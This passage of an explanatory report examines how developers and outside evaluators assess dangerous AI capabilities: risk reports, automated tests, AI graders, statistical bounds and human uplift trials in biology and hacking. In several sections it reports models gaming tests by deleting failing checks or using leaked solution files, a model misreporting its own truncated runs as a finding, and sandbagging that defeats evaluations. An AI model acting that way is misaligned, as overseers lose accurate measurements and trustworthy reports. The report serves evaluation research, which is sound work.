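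By August 2026 the margin was even smaller. In the public version of that month's risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under two times. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the verdict depended on how the people making it treated the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds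 it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

### Company experts judging their own product

The 16 people in the survey worked for the company whose model they were judging. An employee may own shares, want the launch to go well, or not want to hold up everybody else's work. When a question is vague, most people, even honest ones, will lean a little toward the convenient answer. METR also suspected that employees might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form.

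Anthropic says it started with AI research because that is the field it understands best, which is a reasonable defence of asking insiders. Few outsiders know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does or how well the newest model can do that work. The industry's other replies are to separate the people who assess a model from the people who build it, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, and to bring in outsiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes changes to how the company governs and reviews such reports. It also includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment, but a review by Anthropic's own model adds little independence.

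Outside review has had some effect. After METR complained about the missing answer, it expected a correction from Anthropic and updated its review on that basis. But outsiders depend heavily on what the company gives them. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. It ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on background knowledge and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

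Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's review of the February report. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October. Anthropic vetoed neither review and redacted nothing from either. It has since announced new terms that give independent evaluators more access to information. The EU Code now gives its signatories their own reasons to bring in such evaluators.

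METR had much better access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose whether redactions had affected the findings. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger under assessment. But the redactions also prevent other experts from checking most of the evidence behind METR's judgement, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

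## The view that automated tests should lead and people should check them

Some people would base an assessment mainly on automated tests, partly because anyone with access to the model can rerun a test and see whether the score comes out the same, which an outsider can't do with a company's staff survey. Specialists would write the tests, check that they work and read samples of the output, but they wouldn't normally overrule a result because the model felt more or less dangerous than its score.

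Automated tests are also faster than human trials. An uplift trial that can detect a rise from 5% to 15% needs 276 participants, and the developer may have a newer model before they finish. An automated test can be run overnight on every snapshot of a model in training, and signatories to the EU Code commit to running lighter-touch tests of this kind at set points during development. Because the tasks and marking stay the same, scores can be compared across models. If two experts each spend a week with a different model and reach different verdicts, the cause may be the experts rather than the models.

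Automated tests are also easy to repeat, which matters for things a model does only occasionally. If a model completes a dangerous task once in every 50 attempts on average, a person testing by hand who tries ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it, while an automated test that runs 200 times has less than a 2% chance of missing it.

Official guidance is more modest about what these tests can do. In January 2026 the American standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing automated tests, running them and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, says these tests may be most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but can't meet every objective. Later in 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government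 bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on the draft in its *Best Practice*. The Network sees automated tests as a baseline or screening tool, to be used alongside periodic human review. Its guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, uplift trials or the interpretation of results.

### The jobs left for people

Mistakes in writing the tasks probably do the most damage, because a perfectly run test of the wrong skill is useless. Testers who want automatic marking will tend to choose skills that a machine can mark. A multiple-choice question about virology is easier to mark than the ability to see that a cell culture looks unhealthy. The Network warns about this pressure and wants testers to decide explicitly whether automatic marking would distort what they are trying to measure.

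The Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score, so that elicitation doesn't inflate it. That would leave only eight to twelve of Larkfield's 40 invented hacking tasks for the final score. NIST's companion report, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's own questions from its accuracy on the wider class of tasks they represent. If a model solves five of ten held-back tasks, and those ten are a random sample of hacking tasks, its success rate across the whole class could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

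Broken tests can also distort scores. Models sometimes raise their scores by finding the answers online, deleting the checks they are failing or discovering a solution file left in the test environment. Refusals, formatting errors and a badly configured copy of the model lower scores. An average score hides both kinds of problem, so the Network advises testers to read transcripts, especially of failed runs and odd results. Where there are too many to read, testers can have another model scan them, provided people check a sample of its work. Finding no problems in a large sample rules out more than finding none in a small one.

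A recent experiment shows why testers shouldn't leave this job entirely to models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave leading models some of its staff's tasks. One task was to run a pilot study of other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on those models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A developer that relied on such a report would have underestimated the models.

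### Models as graders

Testers use language models as graders because a simple program can check whether a model found the flag in a hacking exercise but can't judge a plan for breaking into a water company. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a way to make these graders match experts. They tried it on AI-written answers about the news, so the results may not carry over to weapons or hacking. Several of the researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such graders.

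The team first interviewed senior experts about particular answers and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The team then adjusted the AI grader until it reproduced the labels well, and tested it on answers they had held back.

| What they judged | Agreement between two experts (α) | AI grader against the experts' final labels (F1) |
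|---|---|---|
| The type of source an answer cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controlled the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer was politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Krippendorff's α is 1 when the experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the grader's flags that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real cases that it flags:

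F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The two columns use different scales, so 0.97 next to 0.69 doesn't mean that the AI grader outdid the experts. A grader can also miss dangerous answers and still have an F1 that looks good. If ten answers in 1,000 are dangerous, and a grader flags ten answers of which eight are dangerous, its F1 for dangerous answers is 0.8, even though it missed two of them.

The experts' standards seem to have mattered a great deal. On spotting bad sources, the guided grader's agreement with experts was 0.79 on Cohen's κ, another measure that corrects for chance, while two AI coding agents that had to invent their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. The guided grader had an advantage in this comparison, since the two agents had no expert labels to learn from and only one round of revision. But even the guided grader's correlation with experts was just 0.37 on which whole answers had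 better sourcing. This figure should worry an assessor most, because whether an attack would work depends on the whole plan.

Automated graders can also be consistently wrong. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports a Cambridge-led study in which three AI models marked 761 undergraduate essays. The models' marks fell in the same degree class as the experts' for only about half the essays, and accuracy stayed between 35% and 65% even when the models had the full marking criteria. The models favoured long essays with wide vocabularies, marked down the best work and marked up the weakest. They gave almost the same mark when they graded an essay again, so a consistency check would not have revealed the problem. Marking down the best work would be a serious fault in a dangerous-capability assessment, because the exceptionally good answers are the ones that matter.

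AI graders may also favour AI work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. More capable models may not be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. In an uplift trial, a biased grader could give higher marks to plans written with the model because they sound like a model, so the trial would show uplift that isn't there. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but the developer would be unable to tell a convincing plan from a workable one.

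A preference for AI work isn't always bias, though. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-written reviews of academic papers beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors, judging blind, preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases, and an AI judge did too. The only good way to tell bias from accuracy is to have people grade some of the same work blind.

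Those human grades can then correct the AI's. One technique the Network suggests is prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form can be done by hand. Suppose an AI grader passes 30% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark a random 200 of these and pass 25%, while the AI grader passed 31% of the same 200. The AI grader's pass rate was six points too high on the sample, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 24%. This corrects the average but not the individual marks, so it won't help anyone find the single answer most useful to an attacker.

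### Ruling out danger with a low score

A low score is most useful when it lets testers stop early. Larkfield could test whether its model can move from one computer to another in a practice network with no defenders. Reaching a real water company's pumps takes the same skill under harder conditions. If the model can't do the practice task, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it will very probably fail at the real one, and Larkfield can skip the trial.

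In the clearest case, a model cannot do the dangerous task D without being able to do the tested task T. The probability that it can do D is then no higher than the probability that it can do T, or P(D) ≤ P(T), whatever else it can do. Most tests provide weaker evidence because T is only easier than D, and usually easier for people. Models' abilities are uneven, so a model that fails at a simple step may still manage a harder one by another method.

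The attacker must also need the model's help with the tested step. Larkfield's gang can already take over an office computer, so failing at that step doesn't make a model less dangerous in the gang's hands.

Elicitation matters even more here than elsewhere in an assessment, because any failure to get the model's best work makes it look safer. METR (2024) advised testers to use the best-performing version of a model and to check that it wasn't noticeably worse than its predecessors at basics like following instructions and using tools. The argument would fail altogether if the model were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It can also fail if the testers spend too little. METR (2026) points out that a score at a fixed budget becomes less useful if performance keeps rising with spending, because a richer attacker could then do better than the testers did.

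Even a score of zero leaves some room for danger. If a model fails all of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate per run is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a success rate of 26%, and one that fails all 100 could still have a rate of 3%. If the true rate were 3%, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy alone isn't enough and that evaluators should also measure reliability. That advice is sensible for someone buying an AI system, but a model's unreliability offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

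### Measuring how much help a model needs

When a model fails every run, testers want to know how close it came. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They first ran each task from start to finish. If the model never succeeded, they divided the task into milestones, started the model afresh at each one and combined the success rates. Where it couldn't pass a milestone, the model produced several options for its next action, and an expert picked the first that seemed likely to make progress. This method is called expert best-of-N, where N is the number of options.

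A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose one option in four is right at each of five steps, and without the expert the model would choose at random. Its chance of completing the task unaided is:

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

Testers would need about a thousand unaided runs to expect one success, but an expert can help the model succeed in a single run and use the choices made during that run to estimate the model's chance of succeeding unaided.

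The researchers' actual formula ranked the options from most to least likely according to the model. Choosing the option at rank i multiplied the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so a first-ranked choice counted as 1/2, a second-ranked one as 1/6 and a third-ranked one as 1/12. Five first-ranked choices gave an estimate of 1 in 32, and five second-ranked choices gave 1 in 7,776.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten harmless tasks that the models of the time could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times without help and compared the results with the estimates from expert-guided runs, in which the expert had 16 options at each step. The estimates were too low for all ten tasks. In one task, the model had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it, submitting each result. It succeeded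 96% of the time, but the method estimated its chance of success at 0.4%.

The formula never gives a step more than a 50% chance of success, however trivial the step is. Eight first-ranked choices in a row have a probability of 1/256, or about 0.4%. A different formula wouldn't solve the problem because, as Højmark and colleagues show, testers could keep adding trivial steps to an easy task until the expert had given as much help as on a hard one, while barely changing the model's chance of success.

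The milestone method was more accurate but also tended to underestimate the success rate, which is a worse error than overestimating it when the goal is to rule out danger. When only the final answer counted, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for seven of the ten tasks. Models can skip a milestone or take the steps in another order, and the method does not count those routes.

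Another weakness of best-of-N is that an attacker may not need the expert. In the earlier example of five steps with one right option in four, the attacker might have a program that recognises a right option, perhaps because the code either runs or crashes. With ten options at each step, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, and the chance of getting through all five steps is about 75%. The same model's chance would be 1 in 1,024 if nobody could easily check its steps.

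An expert's help can uncover behaviour that a model rarely shows on its own, which Højmark and colleagues count as an advantage of the method. But testers should report that the model had help, log each intervention and repeat the task without help. Converting the help into a probability makes the result look more precise than it is.

### What a record of failures supports

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing better methods from the statistics of rare events. More recent work uses a record of failures to set an upper limit on the probability of success, instead of estimating a tiny probability from an expert's choices. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work through a case with four milestones and ten failures at each. At 97.5% confidence, the success rate could still be nearly 9% at every milestone.

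How dangerous that is depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. If each failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, success requires passing four milestones in a row, with a probability of about 0.088⁴, or 6 in 100,000. The record then supports a claim that the attacker's overall chance of success is at most 1%, provided the attacker makes no more than 169 attempts, each being one try at one milestone. If the attacker keeps their progress after a failure, the same record supports the claim for only ten attempts.

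Many cyberattacks are probably closer to the second case, since a hacker who has got into one computer can often stay there while working on the next. By contrast, a ruined cell culture may mean starting again. How much progress a failure loses also determines how much testing a developer needs. If there are four milestones and every failure means a complete restart, the developer needs only about twice as many test runs to allow for an attacker making 16 times as many attempts. If the attacker keeps all progress, the developer needs about 16 times as many runs.

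These limits hold only if the attacker can't skip a milestone and the model does no better in a real attack than it did from the testers' prepared starting points. The test runs can't confirm either condition. The calculated chance would also be too low if success at different steps had a shared cause. Suppose a single prompting trick makes the model succeed at both steps of a two-step task, and an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it. Multiplying the two success rates gives 1 in 100, but the real chance is 1 in 10.

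### When models outscore the experts

Each of these ways of ruling out danger requires the model to fail at something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on its virology quiz. Neither result can rule anything out. Tests like these can rule out danger in weak models but reveal little about the strongest ones, which most need assessing.

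Testers can keep writing useful harder tests for longer in hacking than in biology, because success in hacking is easy to check. They can build a better-defended network and see whether the model gets in. In biology, specialists struggle to write or mark questions that are beyond them, and testing a new protocol may take weeks in a laboratory. Using an AI grader doesn't remove the difficulty, because it may be no better than the tested model at judging whether an answer is right.

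Realistic work still exposes failures in the best models. In the Epoch AI tests, the leading models met 65% of the standards that Hong and colleagues set for human staff, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. In November, Hong found that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's overall index of capabilities, met the standard for an employee. Similar tests in biology could help show that a model can't yet replace a specialist. But people have to do much of the marking, which loses most of the speed and low cost that make automated tests attractive.

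## Do people bring out more of a model's capability, or less?

An automated test measures what a model can do by itself, and an uplift trial measures what people can do with it. Automated tests understate the danger if people bring out more capability than the model shows alone, and a trial can make a dangerous model look harmless if they bring out less. Two studies gave novices in biology models from the same few months of 2025 and got very different results.

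### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their laptops.

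Each participant worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling loops of DNA and using the cells to produce a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled the groups' samples so the assessors couldn't tell who had used AI.

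Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about seven. That range excludes the rise the researchers designed the trial to detect, from 18.8% to 40.4%, but it doesn't exclude a doubling, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds less than seven points. The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

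The models look more useful on parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates is just short of statistically significant (P = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. It is significant (P = 0.025) if the analysis leaves out people who missed too many sessions. The first result is safer to rely on because that analysis keeps the randomised groups intact.

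The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models had got that far. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these 21 results aren't independent evidence. An analysis that allowed for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Another analysis combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added that analysis after seeing how few people had finished the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish one.

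### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to designing DNA fragments in code, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked in one condition, usually on a single task. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which Active Site's participants could also use.

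The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is really a ratio of odds. If p₀ is the accuracy without models and p₁ the accuracy with them, it is:

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. With a 5% baseline, the interval converts to roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times. The bottom of that range overlaps slightly with the top of Active Site's range for a typical laboratory task. The two studies point to different sizes of effect, but they conflict less than "no significant effect" and "4.16 times" suggest.

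On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions, novices scored 0.051 with only the internet and 0.277 with models. Experts without AI scored 0.222. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

On some of the tests, the models did better without the novices:

| Test | Novices with models | Model alone |
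|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average of models) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) |

Comparing novices with the best model is a little unfair, since they couldn't know in advance which model would score highest. On the pathogen test, the novices tied with the average model. They clearly outscored the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. A few participants found questions from that test online. The researchers stopped collecting data for it early, but it is still the least reliable of the tests for showing that people add something.

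Most participants (83%) tried to check what the models told them, but people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who checks a correct answer without understanding the subject may well end up rejecting it.

Access to models made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explains the method, which may have removed the models' main advantage, finding the right information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the result.

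### Smaller, older and larger trials

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory illustrates the limits of very small trials. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had finished. For the other group, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives a total of three, although its account of the attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so neither group's results show what novices would have managed alone.

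Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list the earlier trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. These are now mostly of historical interest:

| Trial | Participants | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, planning a biological attack (2024) | 15 teams, with web search alone or with a model too | Models from summer 2023 | No significant difference (P = 0.64) |
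| OpenAI, biological threats (2024) | 50 experts and 50 students, with web search alone or with a model too | GPT-4 | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, mixed weapons risks (2024) | 30 experts in three groups | Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot | 8 people | A Claude model | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, acquiring a biological weapon (2025) | 8 to 10 people per group | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |

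Most of these trials could have detected only a very large effect. Even so, according to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift found in the last trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, also ran a far larger planning trial, with 527 people. Most had taken a relevant college course, but none had a degree in the subject. They wrote plans for invented chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. One group worked for six hours with an unreleased model, and another worked for six hours with only the internet. A third began with only the internet and came back for four hours on a second day to revise their plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

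To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans raised the least concern. Some of the improvement in revised plans could have come from the extra four hours of work, because nobody spent a second day revising without the model. The extra time doesn't explain the whole radiological result, because the model also helped people who used it from the start. When the test was repeated after Amazon had added safeguards, the results no longer crossed the thresholds.

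In at least one area, new and revised plans changed significantly in opposite directions. A trial of only one kind of plan would therefore have given a misleading picture of what the model did for its users. The graders were estimating whether plans would work, so even this trial provides little evidence about how many people could carry one out.

### Trained people

People with training can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25. The larger gain for experts is consistent with the review's suggestion, though neither gain was statistically significant.

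In a newer Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists wrote a protocol for a virology task. Those using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's results, also counts critical failures, meaning mistakes that would have ruined the work. People averaged 4.3 of these with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

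Oddly, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The later model may have been less useful, but with small groups the difference could easily come from the people. Mythos Preview's figure is 1.3 below Opus 4.5's, which is not much more than the 1.0 gap between the two Opus models, so it's weaker evidence of progress than it looks. The gap between the Mythos Preview and internet groups is better evidence that AI now helps trained biologists with written protocols.

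In hacking, the most skilled people seem to gain the most from AI, at least in competitions. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day contest with 36 challenges run by the training company Hack The Box. Of 1,078 teams, 120 used AI agents, which are models that can run tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Across all skill levels, these teams completed up to 1.4 times as many challenges as the others. Among elite teams, those with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many. However, the agents weren't assigned at random, and a strong team that has already set up good agents may be unusually strong in other ways too, so 4.1 probably overstates what AI added.

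Laboratory trials with experts would be much harder to run than Active Site's trial. In a post for METR, one of the researchers behind that trial points out that expert teams are hard to recruit, and that success is hard to define when the task is to design something new. The researcher wants pilots to begin now, because teams of experts using AI to develop novel weapons are a different threat from novices following known methods.

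### The same hacking challenges, with and without people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the British AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were either novices or people with some technical skill. Half could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. They had up to eight hours to work through three complete attack chains.

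Most of the differences in completion were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by five. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them start but not finish. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, although these differences were not significant either. Refusals also got in the way. Half of the people with AI ran into at least one, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

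A month after that trial came out, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges from Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and model fees came to less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze.

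RAND changed at least two other things besides removing the people, so the result doesn't show that the people had been holding the models back. The models were newer, and they could act on the computer directly, whereas the trial's participants had used chatbots. The results were also partly contaminated, because one model used progress that a different model had already made on the target system. To find out what difference the people made, RAND would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give Claude Code to a new group of novices. Even without those tests, the result matters for safety because anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what the trial's participants could not.

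### Why the laboratory results were weaker

The usual explanation for Active Site's result is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which a model can't teach through text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to handle cells. In an early version of the Los Alamos pilot, a chatbot that accepted audio and visual input repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

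The detailed results don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells takes manual skill and a good eye, yet the models seemed to help most with that, and more than half of the people without AI managed it anyway. The models did badly at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right fragments and reagents, and they often gave people the wrong ones. Participants with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct at about the same rate. The problem there was poor information, and a lack of manual skill can't explain the weak results in RAND's hacking trial either.

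Hands-on skill may also become less of a barrier. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with programming, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. A trial in which people must do everything by hand can't measure this kind of help from a model, though one success in a well-equipped laboratory doesn't mean an attacker could do the same at home.

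A second explanation is that people used the models badly. Forty per cent of the Active Site participants who had AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sickly cells might have got them better advice. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If poor use were the problem, heavier users would probably have done better, but in cell culture neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success.

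This doesn't rule out that the participants used the models poorly, however. People who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide any benefit from asking. Someone can also send a model thousands of words without asking the right question. Zhang and colleagues' results show more directly that novices can fail to use a model's full ability, since the best models alone scored much higher than novices with models on two of the tests. To find out whether more practiced users would do better, a future laboratory trial could give a randomly chosen subset of the people with AI several weeks of practice first, instead of the four hours Active Site gave everyone.

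The choice of tasks probably explains more. Experts write the questions in a virology quiz, so each question already includes the relevant details in the right technical terms. A novice can paste the question into a model and copy the answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them before the model can help. If the model's answer is wrong, the mistake may not show for days. The quiz removes the part of the job that novices are worst at, which would explain why they gain a lot from models at a computer but little in the laboratory.

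Active Site's study and the one by Zhang and colleagues used much the same models, so the models' age can't explain why the results differ. Age does matter when applying either result to today's models. RAND's agents show how quickly a task can go from nearly impossible to cheap, at least in hacking. No comparable laboratory trial has shown how much newer models help novices in biology.

### What practitioners doubt about their own trials

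RAND's interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials suggest several reasons for caution, which Paskov and colleagues group under three standard headings. Construct validity is whether a trial measures what its designers meant to measure. Internal validity is whether the model caused the difference between the groups. External validity is whether the result would hold for other people, places and times.

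The main worry in using a trial to judge misuse is construct validity, or whether the trial measures what it is meant to. One interviewee working on a hacking study wondered why anyone should care about its uplift figure if the practice network wasn't realistic. Active Site's participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to buy materials, set up equipment or combine the separate tasks into one piece of work. The trial doesn't show whether AI would have helped a great deal with those jobs, or whether everyone would have failed at them even with AI.

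Internal validity seems stronger, at least in Active Site's study. Enthusiasm for AI probably didn't inflate the results by making the people who had it try harder, because they thought less of its help as the weeks passed, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Only four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

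The models also changed during the trial. Participants in the AI group got GPT-5 about six weeks in and Opus 4.1 four days before the end. They all got each model at the same time, so the comparison stayed fair. But the result combines several months' worth of models, so it doesn't show the effect of GPT-5 alone.

External validity is harder to ensure. An interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the tools available to the comparison group keep improving too. Suppose that novices succeed 5% of the time without AI, 10% with this year's free models and 15% with next year's new model. If the next trial lets its comparison group use the free models, it will measure an uplift of five points, although AI has tripled the novices' success rate. Small uplifts can add up to a large danger that no single trial shows. Trials should also include a fixed baseline, such as the success rate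 of people without AI.

These interviews were held in July and August 2025, and only one of the 16 people worked for an AI company. The interviewees were mostly thinking about people chatting with models, so their advice is less useful for agents that do most of the work themselves.

### What a trial puts a limit on

Active Site's trial sets a rough upper limit on how much mid-2025 models helped novices. The models probably didn't raise the share who completed the core tasks by more than about seven percentage points, or make success on a typical task more than 2.6 times as likely. Those limits apply to beginners with four hours of training and eight weeks in a laboratory that others had equipped. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. The effect could be larger with a more persistent novice, better software built on the same models, or a newer model.

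No public trial sets a comparable limit for experts. The trials with trained biologists have tested written answers and plans, where AI's help appears to be growing, but it is unknown whether that help would carry over to laboratory work. A null result for novices is weak evidence about experts, because a model could be useless to someone who can't recognise a contaminated culture but very valuable to someone who can.

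An uplift trial sets no upper limit on what a model can do alone. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 0.605 and novices with models scored 0.422, so an assessor who looked only at the novices would have underestimated what was possible. Testing only the model can also lead to an underestimate, since a skilled team may get more out of a model than it achieves by itself. An assessor who wants to rule out a danger needs both results and should go by whichever shows the greater danger.

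The results also need to be recent. When RAND published its finding of limited uplift in hacking on 28 May 2026, models on sale since at least April could already solve every challenge in the trial.

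## What human reviewers can and cannot establish

A tester who watches a model break into a well-defended practice network knows that the model can do it. The tester learns much less from a failed attempt, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or a more patient user. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but that today's tests can't set an upper bound.

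Even a model's apparent success needs checking, because the tester may have supplied the crucial step, or an impressive protocol may contain a mistake that would make it fail. A competent reviewer can usually detect either problem by reading the record of the test and repeating the run.

How much a failure shows depends on how hard people looked. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and that the testers would find it 60% of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has it falls to:

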